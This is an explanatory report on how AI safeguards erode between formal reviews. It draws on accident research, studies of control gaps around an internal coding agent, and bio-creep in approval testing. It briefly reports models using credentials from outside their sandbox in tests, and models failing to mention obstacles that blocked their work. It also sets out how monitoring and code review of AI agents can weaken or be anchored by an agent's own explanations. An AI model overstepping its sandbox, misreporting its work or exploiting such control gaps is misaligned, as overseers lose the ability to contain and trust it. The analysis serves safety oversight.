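# Unreviewed Changes to AI Safeguards: How They Accumulate and Whether Outsiders Can Detect Them

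## What are AI safeguards made of, and how do they change between formal reviews?

Companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, release them with safeguards, which are measures meant to limit harm. Examples include training a model to refuse requests for weapon-making advice, filtering out dangerous answers, and allowing only vetted organisations to use a product. Developers test safeguards in depth when they release a new model. They keep adjusting them between releases, for example to counter a newly discovered attack or to address complaints that the product refuses too much.

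Many small adjustments may add up to weaker protection. The safety margin is the gap between how well safeguards work now and the level at which serious harm becomes likely. Suppose a filter stops 95 of every 100 attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and serious harm becomes likely once it stops fewer than 80. The margin is then 15 attempts in 100, and an edit that lets three more through cuts it to 12 without causing any visible incident. In practice, nobody knows precisely where serious harm becomes likely, so a developer can lose part of its margin without noticing.

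### The layers of a deployed system

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts safeguards into those that limit a model's knowledge, shape its behavior through training, detect and block misuse, or control who gets access. Each kind has known weaknesses, so developers typically use several at once.

An AI system's central component is its model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine the model's answers. Developers build safeguards into the weights by filtering dangerous material out of the training data and training the model on examples of good refusals. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying abilities in place, and further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it. Developers normally publish a system card for new weights, which reports on the model's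 tests and safeguards. One exception came in September 2026, when OpenAI covered two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in an appendix to the existing card for GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026).

The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the developer places before every conversation, and the developer can edit it without retraining the model. Anthropic is the only major developer to publish the prompts of its chat products, according to the programmer Simon Willison. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) uses Anthropic's archive to trace how the wording changed. Willison later found a new paragraph, written for Claude Fable 5.1, that bars guidance on producing or distributing illegal substances. If the model's own description of its prompt is accurate, the archive is incomplete, because Anthropic has not published the separate blocks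 of instructions on memory, web search and ending conversations.

Classifiers are separate models that score requests or answers and can block them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set them to err on the side of blocking. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, said that safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions and promised to reduce false alarms quickly. Two months later, Anthropic reduced them for biology requests without changing the model's name. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company rewrote the rules for which content the biology classifier should allow over several weeks. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), the number of blocked biology requests fell by about 85% in the company's tests.

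Users can usually, but not always, see when a classifier has blocked them. Fortune (2026) described a restriction in Fable 5 that could give users a deliberately weakened answer without telling them. Anthropic disclosed the restriction in the system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Routing decides which model answers. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked Fable 5 request goes to a less capable model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. By 7 August, Constantin noted, blocked biology requests went to Claude Opus 5, a stronger model released in the meantime. People asking those questions therefore reached a more capable system, although there had been no new release of Fable 5 itself. Businesses that build their own software on the model control part of the routing. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list an optional setting that passes refused requests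 to another model and, since 24 July, a default choice of model for each category of refusal.

Access tiers determine who may use a version of a model with fewer restrictions. In June, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. In November, organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes. Enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity programme could also use the model through Claude Security, a code-scanning product, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

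Account monitoring looks for misuse that shows only across many requests, each harmless on its own. This requires storing the requests, so data retention rules and their exceptions are part of the safeguard. Anthropic keeps data from its most capable models for 30 days. Help Net Security reported that some eligible customers can still use those models with no retention until they adopt a system that runs the monitoring on their own infrastructure.

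Developers also use their models internally, often before the public can, and set separate controls on that use. Vaughan (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra Arrives* that, across 54,000 coding tasks inside OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI evidently monitors such work. An outsider cannot tell how much of the drop came from the model without knowing how sensitive the monitor was or whether its settings stayed the same.

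The last layer is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on testing for severe risks and on what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. The framework does not process requests itself. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine set capability thresholds, such as the ability to give a novice significant help with a biological weapon, and nine specify when or how often to test. All twelve provide for revising the policy, and a revision can lower what the developer requires of every other layer.

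Developers publish little about who approves which changes, so the table below is based largely on how each layer works technically. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Layer | Who can change it | How fast | Does a new system card normally follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Training teams | Weeks to months | Yes, or an addition to an existing card |
| System prompt | Product and model-behaviour staff; business customers for their own products | Minutes to hours | No |
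| Classifiers | Safeguard teams | Hours for a blocking threshold, weeks for new rules | No, though a news post may |
| Routing | Engineers; business customers in part | Minutes to hours | No |
| Access tiers | Policy and verification staff | Hours for one customer, weeks for a new programme | Only if a new model arrives too |
| Account monitoring | Misuse and enforcement teams | Hours to weeks | No |
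| Internal-use controls | Security and research staff | Hours to days | No; the next model's card may describe them |
| Safety framework | Senior leadership | Weeks to months | No; the developer publishes a new version of the framework |

### One model under different safeguards

Most of these layers sit outside the model, so a developer can sell the same weights with more or less protection. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, which is the only difference between the two according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on their joint system card. Anthropic began this arrangement with the June versions. Nachez, in *Same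 model, different safeguards*, reported that Anthropic described the protective layer as a configuration it applies when the model runs, separate from the weights.

OpenAI uses an outer layer to compensate for a weakness in two of its models. In two of the company's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions added in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). The tendency remains in the weights, so the omissions would presumably return in full if someone shortened those instructions. Customers who use the models through other software do not have the instructions.

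### Formal review and ordinary engineering

According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members' formal reviews before release usually have two stages. First, the developer tests whether the model has crossed a capability threshold in the developer's safety framework. If it has, the developer applies safeguards, tests them one by one and in combination, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside specialists may also test the safeguards by trying to break them.

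In the review of Mythos 5.2, for example, three outside organisations (the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design) tested the underlying model before release. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1, Help Net Security reported. The results of a review go into the system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities, threat modelling, safeguards and internal deployment, and includes a log of later corrections.

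An ordinary engineering change goes through a much simpler process. In standard software practice, an engineer edits some text or a setting, a colleague reads the edit, and automated tests run. The new version then goes to a small share of users before it goes to everyone. These steps mainly check whether the product still works. Some safeguard changes also get careful safety testing, but outsiders seldom learn which ones. Each developer's own rules, and increasingly the law, determine which changes must go back for formal review.

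An unreviewed change is one that did not go through the formal safety review, whether or not someone approved it in the ordinary course of work. For example, if a product manager deletes a sentence about drug doses from the system prompt to make answers shorter, and a colleague approves the edit, the change is still unreviewed. The term refers only to the process, so an unreviewed change may be harmless.

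An erosive change loosens a safeguard because of convenience, cost, habit or competition, without evidence that the old level of protection was unnecessary. For example, a team makes an erosive change if it has a classifier check only every second answer to speed up the product, and nobody tests what gets through.

Evidence-driven adaptation is a change based on stated evidence about risk or about how well a safeguard works, and it can tighten or loosen safeguards. In the summer of 2026, after a report described a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block that method and cited the report as the reason. An evidence-driven change can still be unreviewed, and a formal review can approve an erosive change.

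### The pace of change

Anthropic's public logs are detailed enough to count its updates. Between 10 May and 9 November 2026, the company added entries to its platform release notes on 70 dates. It launched twelve new models on nine of those dates, an average of one launch date about every three weeks. The shortest gap was six days, between Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Most of the other entries concern prices, tools and account settings. But these entries, Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for its apps and the company's separate announcements together show at least six occasions when Anthropic itself changed a safeguard on models or services already in use.

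| Date (2026) | Change | Direction | Where Anthropic announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Tighter | App notes, but not platform notes |
| 1 July | Restored access, with the improved classifier on Fable 5 | Wider access, tighter filter | Both sets of notes for the access; a separate statement for the classifier |
| 7 August | Rewrote the rules of Fable 5's biology classifier | Looser | News post, but neither set of notes |
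| 6 to 20 October | Made hosted agents obey customers' limits on web search and browsing | Tighter | Platform notes, up to two weeks after the change took effect |
| 7 October | Stopped hosted agents from fetching web addresses that had not already appeared in the session | Tighter | Platform notes |
| 3 November | Listed three older models as carrying its text watermark | Tighter | Platform notes |

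The count leaves out safeguards that arrived with a new model and controls that customers can switch on themselves. Some of those controls matter too. Since 10 September, for example, a customer can let Anthropic's server determine whether an agent's action runs, fails or waits for human approval. A customer who used to approve every action by hand can now skip most of those approvals.

Of the six changes, four tightened protection, one both tightened and loosened it, and one, the August rewrite, only loosened it. The public record of these months therefore doesn't show steady loosening, but it is selective. Both sets of notes omit the August rewrite, though Anthropic announced it elsewhere. Neither set includes smaller adjustments to classifier thresholds or monitoring rules, so readers can't tell from them whether there were none in those six months or several hundred.

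## How can individually reasonable decisions wear down safeguards inside an AI company?

AI companies publish little about their everyday safeguard decisions, so the argument that such decisions can add up to weaker protection comes mostly from research on accidents in other industries. That research describes organisations that gradually lost much of their protection over years, even though competent people were making sensible choices. In 2026, several groups of researchers applied it to AI developers, using public documents and historical comparisons because they had no access to the companies' internal data.

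### Theories from earlier accidents

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pictured everyday work as movement inside a space bounded by bankruptcy, an unbearable workload and unsafe operation. People have a good deal of freedom in how they do a job, and they constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of molecules in a gas. Managers favour cheaper ways of working and staff discover easier ones, which steadily pushes work away from bankruptcy and overload, and therefore toward the edge of safe operation.

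Layered protection tends to hide that edge from people who might turn back if they could see it. When several defences guard against the same accident, weakening one has no visible effect while the others hold. How far one department can safely weaken its defences then depends on how much other departments have already weakened theirs, which it usually cannot see. Rasmussen concluded that layered defences are likely to degrade over time wherever cost pressure dominates.

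One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. He traced the accident to separate choices about added equipment, truck loads, passenger numbers, berth design, crew working patterns and time pressure. The people who made these choices were each trying to run their own part of the business efficiently, and none of them could see how the choices combined. Eventually, a single ordinary act was enough to cause the disaster. Rasmussen thought that if someone had prevented that act, another would very likely have set off the accident later.

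Something similar could happen to an AI product. Suppose one team makes a classifier block fewer requests to reduce false alarms, and relies on account monitoring to catch whatever gets through. The monitoring team is short of analysts, so it checks fewer accounts and relies on the classifier. Each decision is defensible if the other layer stays as strong as it was. No incident follows, and neither team learns that the safety margin has shrunk.

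Rasmussen doubted that wider margins or safety campaigns would solve the problem for long. People tend to use up a wider margin, and a campaign works only while someone keeps it going. He preferred to identify the edge of safe operation and make it visible to the people working near it. Identifying that edge is harder for AI than for a ferry, because an engineer can calculate a ferry's stability.

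Rasmussen's theory does not fully explain why people who examine the evidence at every step still approve the next one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied that question at NASA and looked back on her research in *Theorizing disaster* (2004). In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard, because rubber seals called O-rings had failed to hold back hot gas in a booster rocket. A presidential commission reported that managers under schedule pressure had broken NASA's rules, and Vaughan began her research expecting to write about misconduct. More than a year in, she checked three of the most controversial alleged violations against NASA's procedures and found that the managers had followed the procedures.

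The commission had misunderstood some of NASA's terms. In 1985, after a flight with extensive O-ring damage, managers placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, a status for serious safety issues. The project manager then waived the constraint before each later flight that year. The commission took this to mean that NASA had ignored its own rule, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that recorded an exception after an extra engineering review.

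Vaughan reconstructed nearly a decade of booster decisions from NASA's archived documents and saw the same sequence recur. Engineers found damage after a flight, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. The first such judgement set a numerical standard, which became a precedent for later decisions once the next flight had returned safely. Engineers also tried to fix the seals, for instance by adding heat-resistant putty. The fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Over the years NASA accepted more and more erosion of the seals, in what Vaughan called "an incremental descent into poor judgment". She calls the general process the normalisation of deviance.

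NASA had a formal review that should have stopped this. Engineers at the lowest level spent whole days arguing over thick packages of charts, but the top-level review was down to two pages and ten minutes, and no longer included the contradictory data. Outside safety inspectors visited infrequently and heard only about problems that NASA's engineers already considered serious. Vaughan called this structural secrecy, because the organisation's structure hid the danger even though everyone knew about the damage. An AI company therefore cannot prevent erosion just by sending more changes to formal review. Reviewers who compare each proposal only with the last one they accepted can approve every step of a long decline.

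In other cases the written standard stays the same, but people gradually stop following it. Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* examines an accident of this kind from April 1994, when two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Almost two years of investigation found no culprit. Snook, an army officer and organisational researcher, explained the shootdown as a result of practical drift, his term for the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules* quotes a version of the definition with the phrase "local practice". The word "local" is important because one unit can change its habits while other units still plan around the written rule.

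Outsiders are more likely to notice the kind of change Vaughan described, because when an AI developer formally relaxes a standard, the new wording may appear in its safety framework or in a system card. The published documents stay the same if staff just stop following a written rule.

### Applying the theories to AI developers

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the conditions that preceded earlier disasters are already present at AI developers. They take four mechanisms from earlier research and illustrate them with the Challenger disaster, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

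| Mechanism | Historical case | Parallel that Barkett and colleagues draw |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Challenger: people who wanted to delay had to prove that the launch was unsafe | Competition between companies, and between the US and China, puts the burden of proof on those who urge caution |
| False assurance from prior success | Challenger: each safe return made the next approval easier | Good test results and uneventful releases count as evidence that the next, more capable model is safe |
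| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island: operators handled faults informally, and what they knew did not reach people with authority | Safety teams, product teams and leaders work with different information and incentives |
| Erosion of independent oversight | 737 MAX: Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the regulator was meant to oversee | Developers write, carry out and enforce their own safety frameworks |

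The evidence here is an analogy from three disasters. Barkett and colleagues chose the cases because investigators had documented them unusually well, and they say the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in failure. To estimate that, a researcher would also need to study organisations that faced the same pressures and stayed safe. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in all five industries it covered, but the review collected research on the normalisation of deviance, so it is weak evidence of how often organisations avoid it.

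The closest thing to direct evidence in Barkett and colleagues' paper is testimony from people who left OpenAI, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders. According to the paper, several of these accounts describe standards slipping as one release after another passed without visible harm. The paper leaves a systematic analysis of this testimony to future work. That analysis would need to account for selection bias, since people who resign over safety are not typical of staff.

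Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "smoking gun". The departures and the revisions of safety frameworks fit their theory, but would also fit companies that were learning under difficult conditions. They also see weaknesses in the analogy with NASA and Boeing. An engineer can inspect an O-ring and measure the damage, but people often disagree about whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning sign. AI developers also employ large safety teams and discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did before their accidents. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not help much if the organisation's structure stays the same, though they admit that this is hard to verify.

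*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on many of the same disasters and stresses that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. Good test results for a model therefore do not establish that the company running it is operating safely. The paper also notes that organisations undervalue maintenance, which includes following procedures even when they seem unnecessary. Its argument is general and does not identify which controls inside an AI company are most likely to weaken.

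### A reconstruction of one internal coding agent

In June 2026, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues published a more specific analysis, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They modelled a generic AI developer that uses its own AI agent to write software. The agent can edit the company's codebase, the shared code behind its products and internal tools. They examined how people could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They assumed that the company already monitors the agent, limits its access and has staff review its code.

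The researchers had no access to a real company, so they reconstructed the controls from safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports, legislation and research. They then applied three methods that engineers use to analyse hazards in industries such as aviation.

System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks whether a plan for controlling a hazard is complete. For each control, the analyst asks who operates it, what it acts on and how the operator would learn whether it had worked. AI developers do not publish a single plan of this sort, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from their sources.

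System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines the commands that people and machines give each other. Harm can result when a command is missing, is given in the wrong situation or at the wrong time, or ends too soon. For example, a safety team may shut down an agent only after it has done damage, perhaps because the approval procedure was slow or the alert sat in a queue. Nothing has to break for this to happen. One STPA study generated about 250 scenarios with the help of a language model and grouped them into about 30 types. In one type, repeated harmless alarms gradually make staff slower to react, until they miss a real one. In another, staff overreact to an incident and start to make the opposite mistake.

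The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is used to find risks in work that is going more or less as planned. The analyst divides the work into activities and traces how normal variation in one affects the others. For example, a hurried code review may be harmless on its own but dangerous when the instructions to the agent were vague and the monitoring results came in late.

### Gaps in the published control structure

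The STECA analysis covered 21 control relationships and found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. Developers describe enforcement in some detail, including access controls, monitoring and code review. Most of the enforcement gaps concern quantities, such as whether a delay of about 30 minutes before a person sees an alert is short enough, given how fast an agent works. The sources contain much less about who maintains the rules.

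Four enforcement mechanisms have no named owner for the policy behind them: access control, limits on the commands an agent may run, sandboxing, and automated tests that flag edits to security-relevant code. An engineer might ask to add one command to the permitted list because approvals slow the work down, and a colleague might agree that the command is harmless. After a year the list might contain a hundred such additions. The public sources do not identify anyone responsible for checking whether the whole list still confines the agent. Code reviewers are the only later check, and they judge individual changes rather than the overall level of protection that remains after all of them.

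Carlucci and colleagues also found four tasks that the sources assign to nobody in particular. These are maintaining the policy on what the model may access, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, reporting incidents to the regulator, and pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls.

The last of these leads to what the authors call an asymmetry. In their sources, a named executive can expand deployment by letting staff use a model internally before a full audit is complete, but nobody has matching authority to contract it. The contrast is weaker in the authors' list of controls, where the same executive also makes decisions that can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. But the sources clearly don't give any named person the power to pull back a model that is already in use. They also don't describe any channel through which the executive would learn how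 an early deployment was going.

These are all gaps in public documents. As the paper notes, a company may well have someone in charge of each policy without saying so. But unless the company discloses whose job it is to watch for gradual loosening, an outsider cannot check whether anyone is doing it.

### Four ways that ordinary work can weaken controls

For the FRAM analysis, Carlucci and colleagues divided the company's work into six activities. Developers give the agent tasks, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated tests decide whether the code enters the codebase, and a monitoring team examines sessions after they end. In the background, engineers supply the computing infrastructure, while safety staff and managers set the policies. The researchers looked for ways harm could arise while every activity stayed within its normal range, and found four patterns.

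**Correlated control drift** starts with the policies, because they shape the other controls at once. Over weeks and months, staff grant exceptions to permission rules and delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. They leave review requirements unchanged as the agent produces more code, and they forget to update the system prompt after a model upgrade. Each of these decisions or omissions has an ordinary explanation. But they all come from the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster and fatigue with false alarms, so they weaken several controls together.

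Several layers of safeguards protect no better than one if they all miss the same dangerous changes. Suppose code review, automated tests and monitoring each miss one dangerous change in ten. If their misses are independent, one in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same changes, one in ten does.

This pattern is hard to catch for two reasons. A monitoring rule for a rare disaster may never have caught anything because the disaster hasn't happened yet, so the lack of catches is weak evidence that the company doesn't need the rule. And in two of the four examples, nobody changes a safeguard. A review procedure that suited 50 code changes a day becomes weaker at 500, even though its text stays the same. A company that reviews only changes to its safeguards would miss this.

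**Model swap discontinuity** happens suddenly, when a company gives its agent a new model but the monitoring still fits the old one. The new model may behave in unfamiliar ways or work unattended for much longer. People check the agent's work at certain points in a task, so a model that runs for a day instead of an hour can take many more actions between checks. The paper describes a particular risk when staff receive a new model before it has been fully tested or before the monitoring team has adjusted its tools.

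A mismatch of this kind could also account for part of the drop in flags that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra.

**Codebase saturation** works through a loop. The agent writes code and an explanation, a developer submits both, and reviewers accept them. The agent later reads the codebase as context for its next task. After many rounds, the agent has written much of the material that people and tools use to tell normal code from abnormal code.

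Suppose the agent wrongly regards a security check as redundant. It leaves the check out of new code and writes tests that pass without it. Later reviewers see many accepted examples without the check, so an omission that once looked odd now looks like standard practice. The agent has in effect helped set the standard for judging its own work. This closely resembles what Vaughan describes at NASA, where each accepted flight became a precedent for the next.

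In **rationale-anchored review**, a reviewer reads the explanation that comes with the code first, and may then check whether the code matches that explanation instead of looking for what else it does. Extra time does not solve the problem, according to Carlucci and colleagues, because careful reviewers are also influenced by what they read first. The human check then depends partly on the agent's own account. A company could measure the effect by planting known faults in some code changes and giving half of the reviewers the code without the explanation.

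The authors did not observe any of these patterns at a real company. FRAM is meant for studying how people actually work, but the authors had only descriptions of how work is supposed to go. A language model suggested some of the candidate patterns. They discarded two early ideas, one because the assumed controls made it unrealistic and the other because it was ordinary software quality management. They did not rank the remaining patterns by likelihood or severity, because that would require internal data. The method also assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, so it does not cover an agent that tries to evade them.

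One published figure shows why correlated drift is plausible. Carlucci and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that staff reviewed roughly 30 summaries of flagged activity a week. If that number stays fixed while agents do more work, people review a shrinking share of the work. But the figure comes from one point in time, and Anthropic may have since added reviewers or improved its filters.

### Measurements that could reveal erosion

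The rules that Carlucci and colleagues examined mostly require developers to describe their controls. A description can show that a control exists, but not whether it works as well as it did a year ago, so Carlucci and colleagues want developers to also report operational measurements at regular intervals. The table lists the main measurements and the trend in each that would be a warning sign under the four patterns.

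| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Share of agent activity under monitoring | Falls, or more types of work become exempt |
| Time from an alert to an intervention | Grows, or stays the same while agents act faster |
| Volume of agent-written code relative to reviewers' capacity | Rises |
| Quality of a sample of code reviews | Falls |
| Number and age of exceptions to permission and sandbox rules | Both rise |

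Most of these would help detect correlated drift, but none of them directly measures codebase saturation. To measure that, a company might track what share of its tests the agent wrote, or keep a set of tests that the agent can neither read nor edit.

Publishing the complete data could help attackers, since a list of sandbox exceptions is also a list of weak points. Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose two tiers of disclosure. The public would see aggregated or redacted figures in safety reports. A designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a contractor, would receive all the data in confidence.

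In the public tier, a company could report steady 99% monitoring coverage while the unmonitored 1% shifted from trivial scripts to its most sensitive systems. It could also change how it counts exceptions from one report to the next. The figures would be useful only if the company kept its definitions fixed, and an auditor would need the detailed data to check that it had.

### Is drift only a label that people apply after accidents?

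Every organisation makes exceptions and takes shortcuts. After a disaster, investigators can pick out the ones that led toward it and call the result drift, but the same shortcuts might be seen as efficiency at a company that hasn't had an accident.

Some safety researchers share this concern. According to *Drift Into Failure by Sidney Dekker*, a set of reader's notes on Dekker's well-known book about how organisations drift into failure, drift is a story that people construct in retrospect or from outside, and it is invisible from within. Reiman and Rollenhagen note that people have explained major accidents in hindsight as fitting an existing theory of safety, so even accidents have not always been enough to prove such theories wrong.

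Vaughan also found that hindsight had distorted the official Challenger inquiry. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference the night before the launch, but the commission called only the seven who had opposed launching. The commission also pulled only the boosters' risk charts, and was shocked to find the words "acceptable risk" on them. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle. More than 700 parts were in the same risk category as the boosters, and NASA routinely flew with known flaws. An observer in 1985 therefore could not have used a record of accepted anomalies to predict which part would fail, or whether any would.

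There are two good replies. First, someone reading NASA's records in 1985 could have seen its standards changing without knowing that the change would end in disaster. Vaughan worked through the records from before the accident in chronological order, and they show engineers accepting more damage than they had earlier.

Second, Vaughan ended her 1996 book on Challenger by predicting that the same causes would produce another accident, warning that budget pressure had returned to NASA. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and Vaughan saw the same causes at work. This supports the theory only modestly, because she gave no date and anyone who knew how dangerous the shuttle was might have expected another loss eventually.

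The objection does rule out some uses of the word "drift." A long list of exceptions at an AI company is not in itself evidence of danger. A claim of drift needs an earlier standard and a measurement against it, and both can exist before anything goes wrong. The measurements that Carlucci and colleagues propose would allow this, because each could contradict the prediction of correlated drift. That prediction would be wrong for a company where exceptions stayed few and short-lived and the quality of reviews held up as the volume of code grew. A series of small declines can escape testing partly for statistical reasons.

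### Evidence that developers also tighten safeguards

AI companies do strengthen their protections, sometimes at a cost to themselves. Most of the changes Anthropic announced for existing models and services between May and November 2026 strengthened protections, including the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The sources behind the coding-agent study support the same conclusion. OpenAI reports that it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that staff received around 1,000 moderate-severity alerts for further investigation over five months. Anthropic describes hardware security keys, network segmentation and a rule that especially sensitive assets require more than one person's approval. It also has people review the agent's code before it enters shared codebases. Companies had to build some of these controls specifically for agents, so those add protection. But a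 list of current controls does not show whether each is getting stronger or weaker. Anthropic also says it has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch the behaviour of misaligned models.

Rasmussen's theory allows for tightening, since he expected safety campaigns to counteract cost pressure for as long as someone kept them up. But if both loosening and tightening count as confirmation, the theory can't be tested. A more testable version is that companies tighten safeguards after incidents or public criticism and let them weaken in the quiet periods between. Measurements showing that safeguards held steady or improved through a long, competitive quiet period would count against this version. No AI developer has published measurements over a long enough period to test it.

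Counting the changes that tighten safeguards would not show whether the safety margin had grown either, because the margin also depends on what the models can do. Carlucci and colleagues list a mismatch between safeguards and a model's capabilities as a hazard in its own right. A company could add a new control every month and still lose margin if its models became dangerous faster than its controls improved.

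## How can a series of updates that each pass a test add up to a decline?

Few updates leave a safeguard's effectiveness exactly unchanged, so a developer that tests its updates has to decide how large a drop it will accept. Medical researchers face the same choice when a new drug is cheaper or easier to take than the standard one but may work slightly less well. They usually use a non-inferiority test, which the new drug passes if it is not worse than the standard one by more than a set margin. This test is reasonable for a single change but becomes unreliable over a long series, because each version that passes becomes the standard for the next.

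### Ten updates within the margin

Suppose a filter stops 95% of dangerous requests, and its developer accepts any update that lowers that rate by no more than 2 percentage points. The next ten updates each lower it by 1.5 points. All ten pass, and the filter now stops 80%. Four times as many dangerous requests get through, 20 in every 100 instead of 5. If serious harm becomes likely below 80%, the developer has no safety margin left.

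A frozen baseline is a fixed earlier version that the developer compares every later version against. In this example, the first update passes at 93.5%. The second fails because it brings the filter down to 92%, 3 points below the original. The developer may still decide that 92% is good enough, but someone has to make that decision knowingly.

Medical statisticians call this kind of decline bio-creep. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, explains how it can arise. Researchers show that drug B is non-inferior to drug A, meaning that it is not worse by more than a set margin, and later that drug C is non-inferior to drug B, but nobody checks how well A worked in the first trial. Regulators typically want a margin that preserves at least half of the established drug's effect, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*. If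 three drugs in a row each passed with only half the effect of the one before, the last would have an eighth of the original effect. The migraine paper recommends basing margins partly on the first drug's placebo-controlled trials, which works much like a frozen baseline.

### Which approval rules prevent bio-creep?

Feng, Emerson and Simon applied the idea to machine learning in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019, published in the journal Biometrics in 2021). When they wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only "locked" algorithms, which could not change after approval. It was considering letting manufacturers agree rules for updates in advance and then release updates without further review. An AI developer is in a similar position between formal reviews.

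In the study's model, the manufacturer proposes a new version of its software at each time step. The manufacturer can change anything and learn from the results of earlier proposals. An automatic rule compares the proposal with earlier versions on new patient data and decides whether to approve it. The comparison uses sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable if it loses no more than 5 points on either measure and improves at least one of them. Feng and colleagues compared six approval policies.

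| Policy | What a new version has to show |
|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing, because the manufacturer never updates |
| Blind | Nothing, because every update goes through |
| Reset | That it is acceptable compared with the version in use |
| Baseline | That it is acceptable compared with the first version |
| BAC (bad approval count) | That it is acceptable compared with every version approved so far, under a cap on expected errors |
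| BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) | The same as BAC, but the cap rises when the software demonstrably improves |

The first simulation was designed to produce bio-creep. Proposals alternated between lowering sensitivity by 2.5 points while raising specificity by 1.25, and doing the reverse. Every pair of updates therefore lowered both by 1.25 points. Under Reset, sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%. Under Baseline, BAC and BABR, both measures ended at about 78%.

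Another simulation showed a weakness of the frozen baseline. The original software scored only about 70% on both measures. The proposals improved for fifteen steps, then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. Under Baseline, the manufacturer could replace a good version with a much worse one, as long as it still compared well with the poor original. The software ended at about 75% under Baseline, compared with 80% under Reset, BAC and BABR. A frozen baseline protects the original level of performance but not later gains. An AI developer could protect both by raising the baseline after each proven improvement and never lowering it.

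BAC and BABR also deal with the errors that build up when a manufacturer runs many tests. Feng and colleagues count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. Because every test risks a bad approval, BAC limits the expected number within a moving window of time. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 bad approvals per 15 time steps. Each test uses up part of the limit, and the manufacturer gets that part back once the test drops out of the window.

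BABR instead limits the ratio of bad approvals to proven improvements, so a manufacturer whose software keeps improving can run more tests. Feng and colleagues chose not to divide by the number of approvals, because a manufacturer could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two equivalent versions.

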